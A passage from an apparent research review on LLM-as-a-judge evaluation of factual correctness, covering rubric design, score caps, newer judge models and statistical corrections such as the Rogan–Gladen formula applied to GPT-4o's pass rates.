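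Tan and colleagues do not report how many continuations actually contained false statements, so these results don't show which wording is best. They checked some verdicts by hand and concluded that GPT-4o was the best of the three judges, but they give no figures. The test does show that a rate of factual errors is hard to interpret unless the paper also prints the prompt.

### Separate criteria and described score levels

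A rubric that scores logic and factual correctness separately should prevent the confusion in the first wording, provided the criteria don't overlap. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, GPT-4o scores reasoning steps and recalled medical knowledge separately, each from 0 to 5. But the reasoning score also covers the steps' clinical validity, so a false medical claim could lower both scores. ToxReason's "biological fidelity" has a similar problem, since it mixes mechanism with factual correctness.

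An LLM judge may mix up criteria even when the rubric separates them. The pilot study *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* found that LLM judges detected significant faults but often lowered the score for the wrong criterion.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on what the criterion measures. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges, including GPT-4 but not GPT-4o, with three human raters. On a criterion that raters could verify, agreement between judges and humans was 88% as high as agreement among the humans, but on two subjective criteria it was only 58% and 66% as high.

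Describing each score level can help too. Genovese and colleagues review a study in which GPT-4 and three other models rated the relationship between counsellors and clients in 859 online therapy sessions. Detailed scoring guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%. The best set-up, GPT-4 with the guidelines and step-by-step reasoning, reached a correlation of only about 0.50.

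*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests why descriptions are sometimes not enough. Judges came closest to human raters when a level described something visible in the text, such as how well an essay's sentences connect. They did worse when the level depended on a convention that only the raters knew. For example, raters may score a language learner's essay by comparing it with other learners' essays, which a judge given only one essay can't do.

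What counts as a "minor factual error" likewise depends on convention, and toxicologists could disagree about whether the glycogen error is minor. A rubric can settle this by defining an error as minor only if the causal explanation still works without the false claim. GPT-4o had no such definition when it treated a serious legal error as minor on the Polish exam.

### Yes-or-no items

A rubric can avoid score levels by breaking the evaluation into yes-or-no questions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) does this for legal reasoning with LEGIT, a benchmark in which models predict how Korean courts decided civil and administrative cases. A language model turned each court's judgment into a tree of issues, and the researchers corrected the 300 trees used for testing. For example, if a family claims insurance money after a death,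 one issue is whether the policy covers the death. The issues below it are whether the death was sudden, accidental and due to an external cause.

For each issue, the judge decides whether the response mentions it and whether the response reaches the court's conclusion. If there are N issues below the main claim, the score out of 10 is:

score = 5 (if the final order is correct) + 2 × (issues mentioned / N) + 3 × (issues mentioned and decided correctly / N)

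A response that gets the final order right, mentions three of four issues and decides two of them correctly scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.

Two groups of licensed lawyers graded responses to 44 cases with this rubric, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges, which did not include GPT-4o, reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. Half of the points depend on the final order, which is fairly easy to check, so agreement on the reasoning alone may have been lower.

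Judges given the same rubric still differed in how well they agreed with the lawyers. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model had alphas of 0.53 and 0.20 with the lawyers. Even the better judges erred mostly in one direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash often credited a response with an issue or conclusion that the lawyers had rejected, but seldom rejected one that they had accepted. Lee, On and colleagues found that it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right ones but not the same.

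A judge could make this mistake with the paracetamol rationale. If the rubric item is "Does the explanation say how the liver neutralises the by-product?", the judge might accept glycogen as close enough. It would be less likely to do so if the item were "Does the explanation say that glutathione neutralises the by-product?"

Lee, On and colleagues also tried a single score from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment as a reference and descriptions for scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10. Every pair of LLM judges agreed more when they used the issues than when they gave this single score. This supports the claim that yes-or-no items make scores depend less on the choice of judge. The comparison was only between LLM judges, so it doesn't show whether these items bring the scores closer to the lawyers'.

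Yes-or-no items can also separate false statements from omissions. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment Between User-Generated Ophthalmology Questions* uses a factual criterion that fails an answer if it contains any incorrect clinical information or contradicts the reference. An answer can omit details or add correct ones and still pass. A pass is supposed to mean that the judge found nothing false, unlike the "mostly correct" label in Cheung and colleagues' materials science benchmark. But a wrong date and a wrong dose both fail an answer, and the researchers supplemented the yes-or-no verdict because it could not show such differences.

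### Limits on the score after a serious error

If a rubric has several score levels, researchers can set a maximum score for a response with a serious error. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SC-Arena*, do this in a benchmark about the biology of individual cells. The judge is GPT-4o-mini. For the scientific questions, it receives a reference answer, the abstract of the paper that the question came from, and the most relevant passage. It then scores the answer from 0 to 5 under these rules:

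- An answer with any factual error can't get a 5.
- An answer with a conceptual or mechanistic error that undermines the reasoning can't get more than 3. The prompt's example is confusing something that stimulates the immune system with something that suppresses it.
- An answer that is vague or lacks detail, but contradicts nothing, can get a 4.

These rules target errors that a judge notices but excuses. On the Polish exam, GPT-4o noticed a legal error and still gave nearly full marks. A similar rule would have prevented this, provided that GPT-4o recognised the error as serious. A limit on the score does not help with errors that the judge misses, such as the citations of non-existent articles of law in the same exam.

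A limit of 3 is also fairly generous. The benchmark converts a 3 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and the researchers treat an average of 60 as a pass. A model could therefore reverse the mechanism in every answer and still pass.

To check GPT-4o-mini, two experts chose the better of two answers to each of 30 scientific questions. The judge's rankings correlated at 0.82 with the experts' preferences. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini can put the answers in the right order, but it doesn't show that the scores are at the right level. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues did not run the judge without the limits, so the limits' effect on the scores is also unclear.

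### Scored examples and guidelines

Another way to convey the experts' standard is to show the judge some of their scores. Krolik, Mahal and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4o in *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation*. A medical team wrote 94 questions about six patients' records, along with correct answers. The team and GPT-4o each scored a system's responses from 0 to 3 on six criteria. The researchers then added ten examples to the prompt, each with the team's scores and reasons, and tested GPT-4o on the other 84 responses. Later, they added guidelines, based on the team's feedback, on which medical information to prioritise.

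The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between GPT-4o's score and the team's:

| Criterion | Initial prompt | With examples | With examples and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Medical correctness | 1.46 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Completeness | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Hallucination | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| All six criteria | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

With the initial prompt, GPT-4o's error of 1.46 for medical correctness was hardly better than that of a judge picking scores at random, if it was better at all. A random judge would be off by 1.5 points on average when the team gave a 0 or a 3, and by 1 point when the team gave a 1 or a 2.

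In this study, most of GPT-4o's apparent weakness at judging facts, compared with logic, disappeared when the instructions improved. With the initial prompt, its error was 0.54 points larger for medical correctness than for coherence, the criterion closest to logic. With the examples and guidelines, the difference was 0.08.

However, the mean absolute error doesn't show whether GPT-4o's scores were too high or too low. If it was too strict at first, the examples and guidelines may have brought its scores closer to the team's by making it more lenient, as MolReasoner's instruction to be generous was meant to do. The guidelines may also have fitted the test responses too closely. A member of the team had reviewed all of GPT-4o's initial evaluations, and the researchers don't say that they set aside new responses for the final test.

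Krolik and colleagues print only one case in full, and in it GPT-4o was stricter than the medical team and partly right. The question was whether a patient had been prescribed treatment for asthma. The response listed benzonatate, a cough medicine, among the asthma drugs. The medical team missed this mistake and gave the response 3 on every criterion. GPT-4o identified it and gave 2 for medical correctness, hallucination and completeness. The error calculation would count these differences as errors by GPT-4o.

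GPT-4o's reasons were less convincing than its scores. It wrote that benzonatate made the list less complete, but adding a wrong drug can't do that. The list was incomplete because it left out five of the eight items in the correct answer, which GPT-4o did not mention. GPT-4o also described the response as highly succinct but gave it only 2 out of 3 for succinctness.

Genovese and colleagues describe a study of clinical summaries in which adding examples made GPT-4o and some other judges worse. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research on essays and instruction-following in which representative examples, extra context and scoring each criterion in a separate call tended to improve agreement with humans, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

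### A stricter judge or a better one

A new rubric can make a judge stricter without making it better at telling good responses from bad ones. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* using the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good response above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their judges, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, assessed whether answers to medical questions left out anything important.

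On one dataset, Llama used a five-level rubric and flagged 27% of the incomplete answers. The researchers then added scored examples, an instruction to search for omissions and a series of reasoning steps. With these additions, Llama flagged 68% of the incomplete answers, but it also flagged more of the complete ones, so its AUC barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.64.

Adding examples and more detail to a three-level rubric raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues' conclusion that neither addition improved the judges' ability to discriminate is therefore a little too strong. The AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.66 in all the comparisons they considered valid.

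These results concern completeness, which may be harder to judge than factual correctness because the judge has to identify what is missing. In the dataset from the Llama example, GPT-4.1 labeled answers as complete or incomplete using clinicians' criteria, so the labels were not purely human. In the other dataset, clinicians identified the omissions themselves, and no judge had an AUC above 0.56.

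The judges and clinicians often had different reasons even when they agreed. Their reasons fully matched for only 24.6% of the answers that both considered incomplete. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning to avoid weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge objected that the answer did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, or say when to seek help. An agreement statistic would count this as a success. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that the same happens with factual correctness, since GPT-4o often rejected flawed medical solutions without identifying the error the expert had marked.

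### Agreement among judges

Researchers sometimes test a rubric by checking whether several LLM judges give the same scores with it, since this costs much less than hiring experts. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) shows that sharing a rubric can itself increase this agreement. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between judges was 0.22 in one experiment and 0.25 in another. When the judges shared only the names of the criteria, without descriptions, the correlations rose by 0.32 and 0.45.

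The experiment shows that agreement between LLM judges can more than double even when they receive no new information about what is true. It doesn't establish on its own the paper's claim that most of the reported agreement between LLM judges is a "Shared Illusion". Judges that choose different criteria are assessing different things, so their scores should differ, and sharing the criteria may simply make them assess the same thing.

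*Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying parts of a rubric, chosen without using human scores, made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with humans. A clearer instruction can lead every judge to the same wrong interpretation. Agreement among judges may still help researchers find bad rubric items. The paper cites a method that removes items on which LLM judges disagree, which raised agreement with human labels on one benchmark.

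### A weak and a strong factual criterion

The following criterion for the paracetamol rationale is weak:

> Accuracy: Is the explanation accurate and well reasoned? Score it from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

GPT-4o could notice the glycogen error and still give a 3, because the conclusion is right and the steps follow from one another. A stronger version would be:

Under the factual correctness rubric, GPT-4o judges only whether the claims in an explanation are true, ignoring the writing style and whether the steps follow from one another. It checks the claims against a textbook passage: "The liver neutralises the toxic by-product of paracetamol with glutathione. A large overdose exhausts the glutathione, and the by-product then kills liver cells." It lists every factual claim, marks each one true, false or unsettled, and quotes the words in the passage that settle it. A substance must be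 the one named in the passage, not a related one, and a mistake counts once even if later steps repeat it. For each false claim, GPT-4o also says whether the explanation of the damage depends on it. An explanation scores 4 if it has no false claims, 3 if it has false claims but depends on none of them, 2 if it depends on one, and 1 if it depends on two or more.

The opening instruction keeps logic and style out of the score, as Tan and colleagues' second wording did in part. The passage gives GPT-4o the fact it needs, and the list makes it check the claim about glycogen even though the final answer is correct. The rule about substances is there because LEGIT's judges accepted similar concepts as equivalent. GPT-4o can answer "unsettled" instead of guessing when the passage doesn't cover a claim.

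The rationale gets a 2 under the rule about counting a mistake once. Without that rule, a strict judge might treat step 3, which refers back to the glycogen, as a second false claim and give a 1. The score levels also cap a rationale at 2 if its explanation depends on a false claim, however much correct detail it includes. A program should work out the score from GPT-4o's list, because GPT-4o's scores don't always match its own reasons, as the asthma case showed.

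Researchers could add two scored examples about other drugs, one well written but false and the other clumsy but true, to show that good writing earns no points. But examples have made GPT-4o worse on at least one task, and the strong criterion is already much more complex than the weak one, so adding examples might not help.

To find out, researchers could take a set of true rationales, copy each one with one false claim, and have GPT-4o grade both sets with each criterion. Under the strong criterion, GPT-4o should give low scores to more of the false copies. If it also gives low scores to many more of the true rationales, the new wording may only have made it stricter.

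## Whether newer judges or statistical correction remove the error

If GPT-4o over-rates factual correctness even with a good rubric, researchers can switch to a newer judge. They can also correct GPT-4o's average score by using an expert-graded sample to estimate how often its verdicts are wrong.

### Newer judges in medicine and law

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini. Seven human evaluators had scored summaries of patients' records on nine attributes, and the judges used the same form to score 40 of them. The researchers compared the median of the human scores with the median of seven runs of each judge. o3-mini's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human scores and were closer to them than GPT-4o's on almost every attribute.

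In one case, GPT-4o gave a summary 5 out of 5 for synthesis because it grouped related medical themes. The median human rating was 2. o3-mini also gave it 2, on the grounds that the summary grouped its statements only loosely and did not prioritise the patient's acute problem.

o3-mini's advantage was largest for synthesis, organisation and citation of sources, so the study is weaker evidence that it notices more false statements. Recchia and colleagues' results are more direct, since o3-mini passed less than half as many flawed medical solutions as GPT-4o did.

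o3-mini's scores were still slightly off in level. The median difference between o3-mini and the humans was 0, but the middle half of the differences ran from 0 to 1, and a significance test showed that they leaned in one direction. When several copies of o3-mini discussed each summary, the intraclass correlation fell to 0.768, but the differences no longer leaned significantly either way.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges, all newer than GPT-4o, on short medical answers. Five models filled in the blanks on 3,800 flashcards for German medical students. Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, and an answer with a false statement counted as incorrect. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians, almost as high as the 0.709 for a physician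 compared with the rest of the panel.

Four of the five models that both wrote and judged answers still rated their own more favourably than judges from other model families did. Physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise, and did so more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.51% of cases. A judge that cannot identify the substance that neutralises paracetamol's by-product will therefore probably return a verdict anyway.

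There is also some evidence that newer judges don't over-rate legal reasoning as GPT-4o did on the Polish exam. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded 45 solutions to German law cases on a 100-point scale, using a reference solution and a ten-part rubric. Three legal reviewers graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The judge's average score was within 0.01 points of theirs. The exam, the rubric and the quality of the answers all differed from the Polish study, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model.

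Individual scores were much less accurate than the average. GPT-5.4-mini's score for a solution was typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' mean. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, with an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest of their three scores.

Close agreement with experts can also mean that the judge shares their biases. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, studied answers to questions about a German guideline on oral cancer. Only some of the models could look up the guideline. An LLM judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those of three surgeons and were within one point of theirs 95.7% of the time. The surgeons were not supposed to know which answers came from models with access to the guideline, but they guessed correctly 98.5% of the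 time.

The surgeons' standard also changed. Their average score for one system rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between two rounds of grading, which the researchers attribute to the surgeons' expectations. The judge gave the same system an average of 4.58 for accuracy. If the surgeons' averages are also for accuracy, the judge was too lenient by the first round's standard and too strict by the second's. Vollmer and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as evidence that the judge and the surgeons use the scale similarly, not that the judge is free of the surgeons' bias.

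### Newer judges and flawed reasoning

Results are worse when judges have to find faults in a chain of steps. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 handwritten solutions from high-school maths exams and had four models grade the transcripts. The judges saw a reference solution that listed the points for each step. The researchers also had the judges grade 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models:

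| Judge | Students' solutions: same score as the expert | Students' solutions: off by 2 points or more | Models' solutions: same score as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

A second human grader gave the same score as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 students' solutions, and their scores never differed by 2 points or more. People could apply the rubric consistently, so unclear scoring rules can't explain most of the judges' errors.

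Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least 2 points. In 26 cases, the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for an error, and Gemini 3 Pro often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. GPT-4o treated serious errors as minor on the Polish exam, so a much newer model has a similar problem.

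The figures for models' solutions are more relevant to grading rationales, and they are clearly better. Some of the improvement could come from the mix of solutions, since completely right or wrong solutions are easier to score than ones that deserve partial credit.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether judges notice bad steps that lead to a correct answer. They took correct solutions to maths problems and damaged the reasoning in 1,001 cases while keeping the final answer. They removed a step, shuffled the steps, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted a fact from the question so that the solution relied on a missing number. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means flawless.

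Newer models did much better on the damaged solutions, but none did well. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, gave full marks to 74.8% of them, GPT-5 to 48.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1% and Claude Fable 5 to 16.6%. When the final answer was also wrong, no model gave full marks more than 2.6% of the time.

The contrast suggests that the judges relied on the final answer. To test this, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the steps unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. A grader who was lenient about the steps would also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so the flips alone don't prove that the right answer had kept the models from noticing the flaws. In a second test, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal representation of the answer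 with that of a wrong one. The models then criticised the steps much more often in their written reasoning.

Some of the flaws are debatable. In one circular solution, Jeff must have 20 trucks because 20 trucks and twice as many cars make up his collection of 60 vehicles. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that this was equivalent to t + 2t = 60. The solution is full of invented principles and never derives the answer, but it contains a valid check, so a teacher might give it some credit.

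People also had difficulty with missing steps. When 195 American adults with at least a secondary education graded solutions, they judged 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly, but their accuracy was close to chance when a step was missing. They graded only the easier problems, so the comparison with the models is imprecise.

These results concern logic, since the damaged solutions rarely contain a false statement about the world. They suggest that LLM judges need help with logic as well as facts. They also suggest a risk for the paracetamol rationale, whose final answer, "yes", is correct. A judge that reaches the same answer itself may not closely check what the rationale says about glycogen.

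### Correcting a pass rate

Researchers who can't eliminate a judge's errors can still estimate their effect on an average. Suppose GPT-4o passes or fails each of a large set of rationales, and experts grade a calibration sample that GPT-4o has also graded. The sample gives two numbers:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of correct rationales that GPT-4o passes.
- *Specificity* is the share of incorrect rationales that GPT-4o rejects. It equals 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

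Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works equally well for a judge:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula follows from counting the rationales that pass. They include the correct ones that the judge accepts and the incorrect ones that it wrongly accepts:

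observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the formula above. If GPT-4o passes 80% of the rationales, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the estimated true rate is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. Out of 1,000 rationales, 727 would be correct and GPT-4o would pass 691 of them. It would also pass 109 of the 273 incorrect ones, for a total of 800.

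The answer depends heavily on the specificity. If it is really 0.40, the estimate falls to 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57.

The same judge can over-rate one model and under-rate another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of error cancel out when

true rate = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

The judge passes too many rationales overall when the share of correct ones is below that rate, and too few when it is above. For the judge in the example, the rate is 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. It would over-rate any model whose rationales are correct less often than that, with the largest errors for the worst models. Uncorrected scores would therefore make weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

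This is also why subtracting a fixed amount can give the wrong result. Suppose half of the rationales in the calibration sample are correct. The same judge would pass 67.5% of them, 17.5 points too many. In a new set where 90% are correct, it would pass 89.5%. Subtracting 17.5 points would give 72%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same problem with prediction-powered inference, a popular method that adjusts the judge's average by its average error in the calibration sample.

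Statistical correction can't fix the scores of a judge that hardly distinguishes good rationales from bad ones. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes both at the same rate, and the correction formula's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is zero. M. and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini approved 97% of failures on differential reasoning, a specificity of 0.03. Even with perfect sensitivity, the denominator would be only 0.03, so a change of one percentage point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected estimate by about 33 points.

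### A correction applied to GPT-4o

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) used the formula with GPT-4o as the judge. Models answered 962 questions about patients' hospital discharge notes, and GPT-4o decided whether each answer gave the same key facts as a clinician-checked reference answer. Three medical students graded 100 answers from BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, and their majority verdict was the standard.

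GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 94% of the answers, and the students agreed with it on 89%, 87% and 80%. The students had an advantage because each one's vote counted towards the majority. But 87 of the 100 answers were correct, so a judge that passed everything would have scored 87%. Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.75.

GPT-4o passed 83 of the 87 correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.954) and rejected 11 of the 13 incorrect ones (a specificity of 0.846). With these rates, its errors balance when 77% of answers are correct. The corrections to the models' ordinary answers, without any of the study's methods for improving them, show the effect:

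| Model | Passed by GPT-4o | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 96.3% |

GPT-4o had overrated the weakest model and underrated the three strongest, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 38.6 to 48.2 points.

The specificity is based on only 13 incorrect answers, though, and its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 98%. Liao and colleagues report BioMistral's corrected accuracy as 48.1% ± 5.0, but that margin seems to reflect only the variation between subsets of the questions. Including the uncertainty about GPT-4o's error rates gives an interval of about 25% to 57%, using the method described below.

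The three students' verdicts are also an uncertain standard, since their kappa with one another was only 0.287. They disagreed mainly because one of them, who had not yet started clinical training, was stricter than the others. The formula treats the majority verdict as the truth, so any mistakes in that verdict carry over into the sensitivity and specificity.

Liao and colleagues also describe the sample inconsistently. They say the 100 answers were a random sample of which GPT-4o had passed 63%, to match its pass rate for BioMistral as a whole. But in the counts used for the correction, GPT-4o passed 85. Those counts may describe a different sample, in which case the error rates may not apply to the full set.

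### How many expert grades a correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. It starts from the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate, t is the corrected rate, and n is the number of rationales the judge graded. The calibration sample contains m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct rationales. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction, with small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

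Having GPT-4o grade more rationales shrinks only the first term. After a few thousand, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration sample. In the BioMistral example, about nine-tenths of it comes from the 13 incorrect answers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 expert grades are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. The judge has a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90, and passes 30% of responses. But the corrected rate is exactly 0, so the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 50% of responses, 200 expert grades divided equally between correct and incorrect responses would give an interval about 0.21 wide. Narrowing it to 0.1 would take roughly 900 grades.

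Choosing the sample carefully helps. The researchers suggest a pilot with about ten responses of each kind, then more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. For a judge that often accepts false claims, that usually means more incorrect rationales. But nobody knows which rationales are incorrect until an expert has read them. Planting errors in correct rationales would be quicker, but planted errors may be easier or harder for a judge to detect than natural ones.

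In simulations with 200 calibration items, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as they should, while the uncorrected intervals almost never did. Another test used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models tested.

If experts are grading a sample anyway, researchers could ignore the judge and report the experts' average. This would have been the better choice on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues examined gave a more precise estimate after correction than the same number of human grades alone. By their formula, correction can be worthwhile for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity only if both exceed about 85%, and even then only if roughly half of the responses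 are correct. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Statistical correction can save a great deal of work when a researcher evaluates many models, because one calibration sample could serve for all of them. Grading rationales by hand requires a new sample for each model. Liao and colleagues measured GPT-4o's error rates on BioMistral's answers and applied those rates to four other models. This is valid only if GPT-4o makes errors at the same rates whichever model wrote the answer.

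### When the error rates change

The Rogan–Gladen formula works even if the share of correct rationales differs between the calibration sample and the full set, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both varied by subject for GPT-4o in Recchia and colleagues' study. It passed 98% of correct medical solutions and rejected 48% of flawed ones, whereas in graduate-level science it passed 66% of correct solutions and rejected 75% of flawed ones. If GPT-4o passed 60% of a new set of solutions, the corrected share of correct solutions would be 17% using the medical figures and 85% using the science figures.

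How well a judge agrees with experts can depend as much on who wrote the text as on its subject. Nagl and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with a version of the alt-test, comparing its grades and those of five reviewers with the grades of the person who had written each case. The judge did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, which is enough to pass, but it matched none of them on solutions written by language models. All five other judges in the study, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the same drop.

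These results are uncertain because each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 solutions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's overall winning rate is 0.15 to 0.95, so even its pass is tentative. But its correlation with the blind reviewers was also lower for models' solutions (0.64) than for people's (0.76).

In Mao and colleagues' study of maths solutions, by contrast, all four judges were more accurate on models' work than on humans'. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge validated on human writing will do better or worse on a model's rationales. They need a calibration sample from the same kind of author, in the same subject, graded by the same version of the judge with the same prompt.

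Estimating error rates separately for different groups of responses is a partial remedy. A conference poster by Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggests grouping responses by a feature that affects the judge, such as length, correcting each group with its own rates, and then averaging the results. Grouping by the model that wrote the rationale would also work. But each group needs enough correct and incorrect examples, so four groups could require about four times as many expert grades.

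The poster also extends the correction to scales with more than two levels. For each score an expert would give, researchers estimate how often the judge gives each possible score, in place of sensitivity and specificity. On a scale from 1 to 5, this requires estimating 20 separate rates. A small calibration sample may contain hardly any rationales that the experts scored 1, which are needed to measure over-rating.

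Researchers who kept the rationales and verdicts can apply any of these corrections to old results without rerunning GPT-4o, so its withdrawal need not stop them.

### Correcting individual scores

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the overall pass rate but doesn't identify which passed rationales are wrong. If GPT-4o passes 80% of rationales and the formula lowers the estimate of correct ones to 73%, a clinician still can't tell from the correction whether to trust a particular explanation.

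Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a method called Bridge that does adjust individual scores. It has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible score to a response, either from the model's word probabilities or by running it many times.
2. Convert these probabilities into a single number that represents how highly the judge rates the response.
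3. Use a set of human scores to fit a regression that predicts the human score from this number and from features of the response, such as its length or tone.

If GPT-4o scores long rationales too generously, the regression estimates how much to deduct for length. It then outputs a probability for each score a person might give, so a 4 from the judge might become a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 3. Maia Polo and colleagues report that the method brought six LLM judges closer to human ratings on two benchmarks, using only a small number of human scores.

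Bridge can correct only for differences that show up in the judge's score or in the measured features. Suppose two versions of the paracetamol rationale have the same tone and almost the same length, but one wrongly names glycogen as the substance that neutralises the by-product, while the other correctly names glutathione. If GPT-4o gives both a 5 for factual correctness with equal confidence, the regression will give them the same adjusted score. It might lower both to 4, because GPT-4o's 5s are often too generous, but that would make the correct version's score less accurate. To separate them, the regression would need a feature that records whether each version's claim is true, and someone would have to check the claims to supply it.
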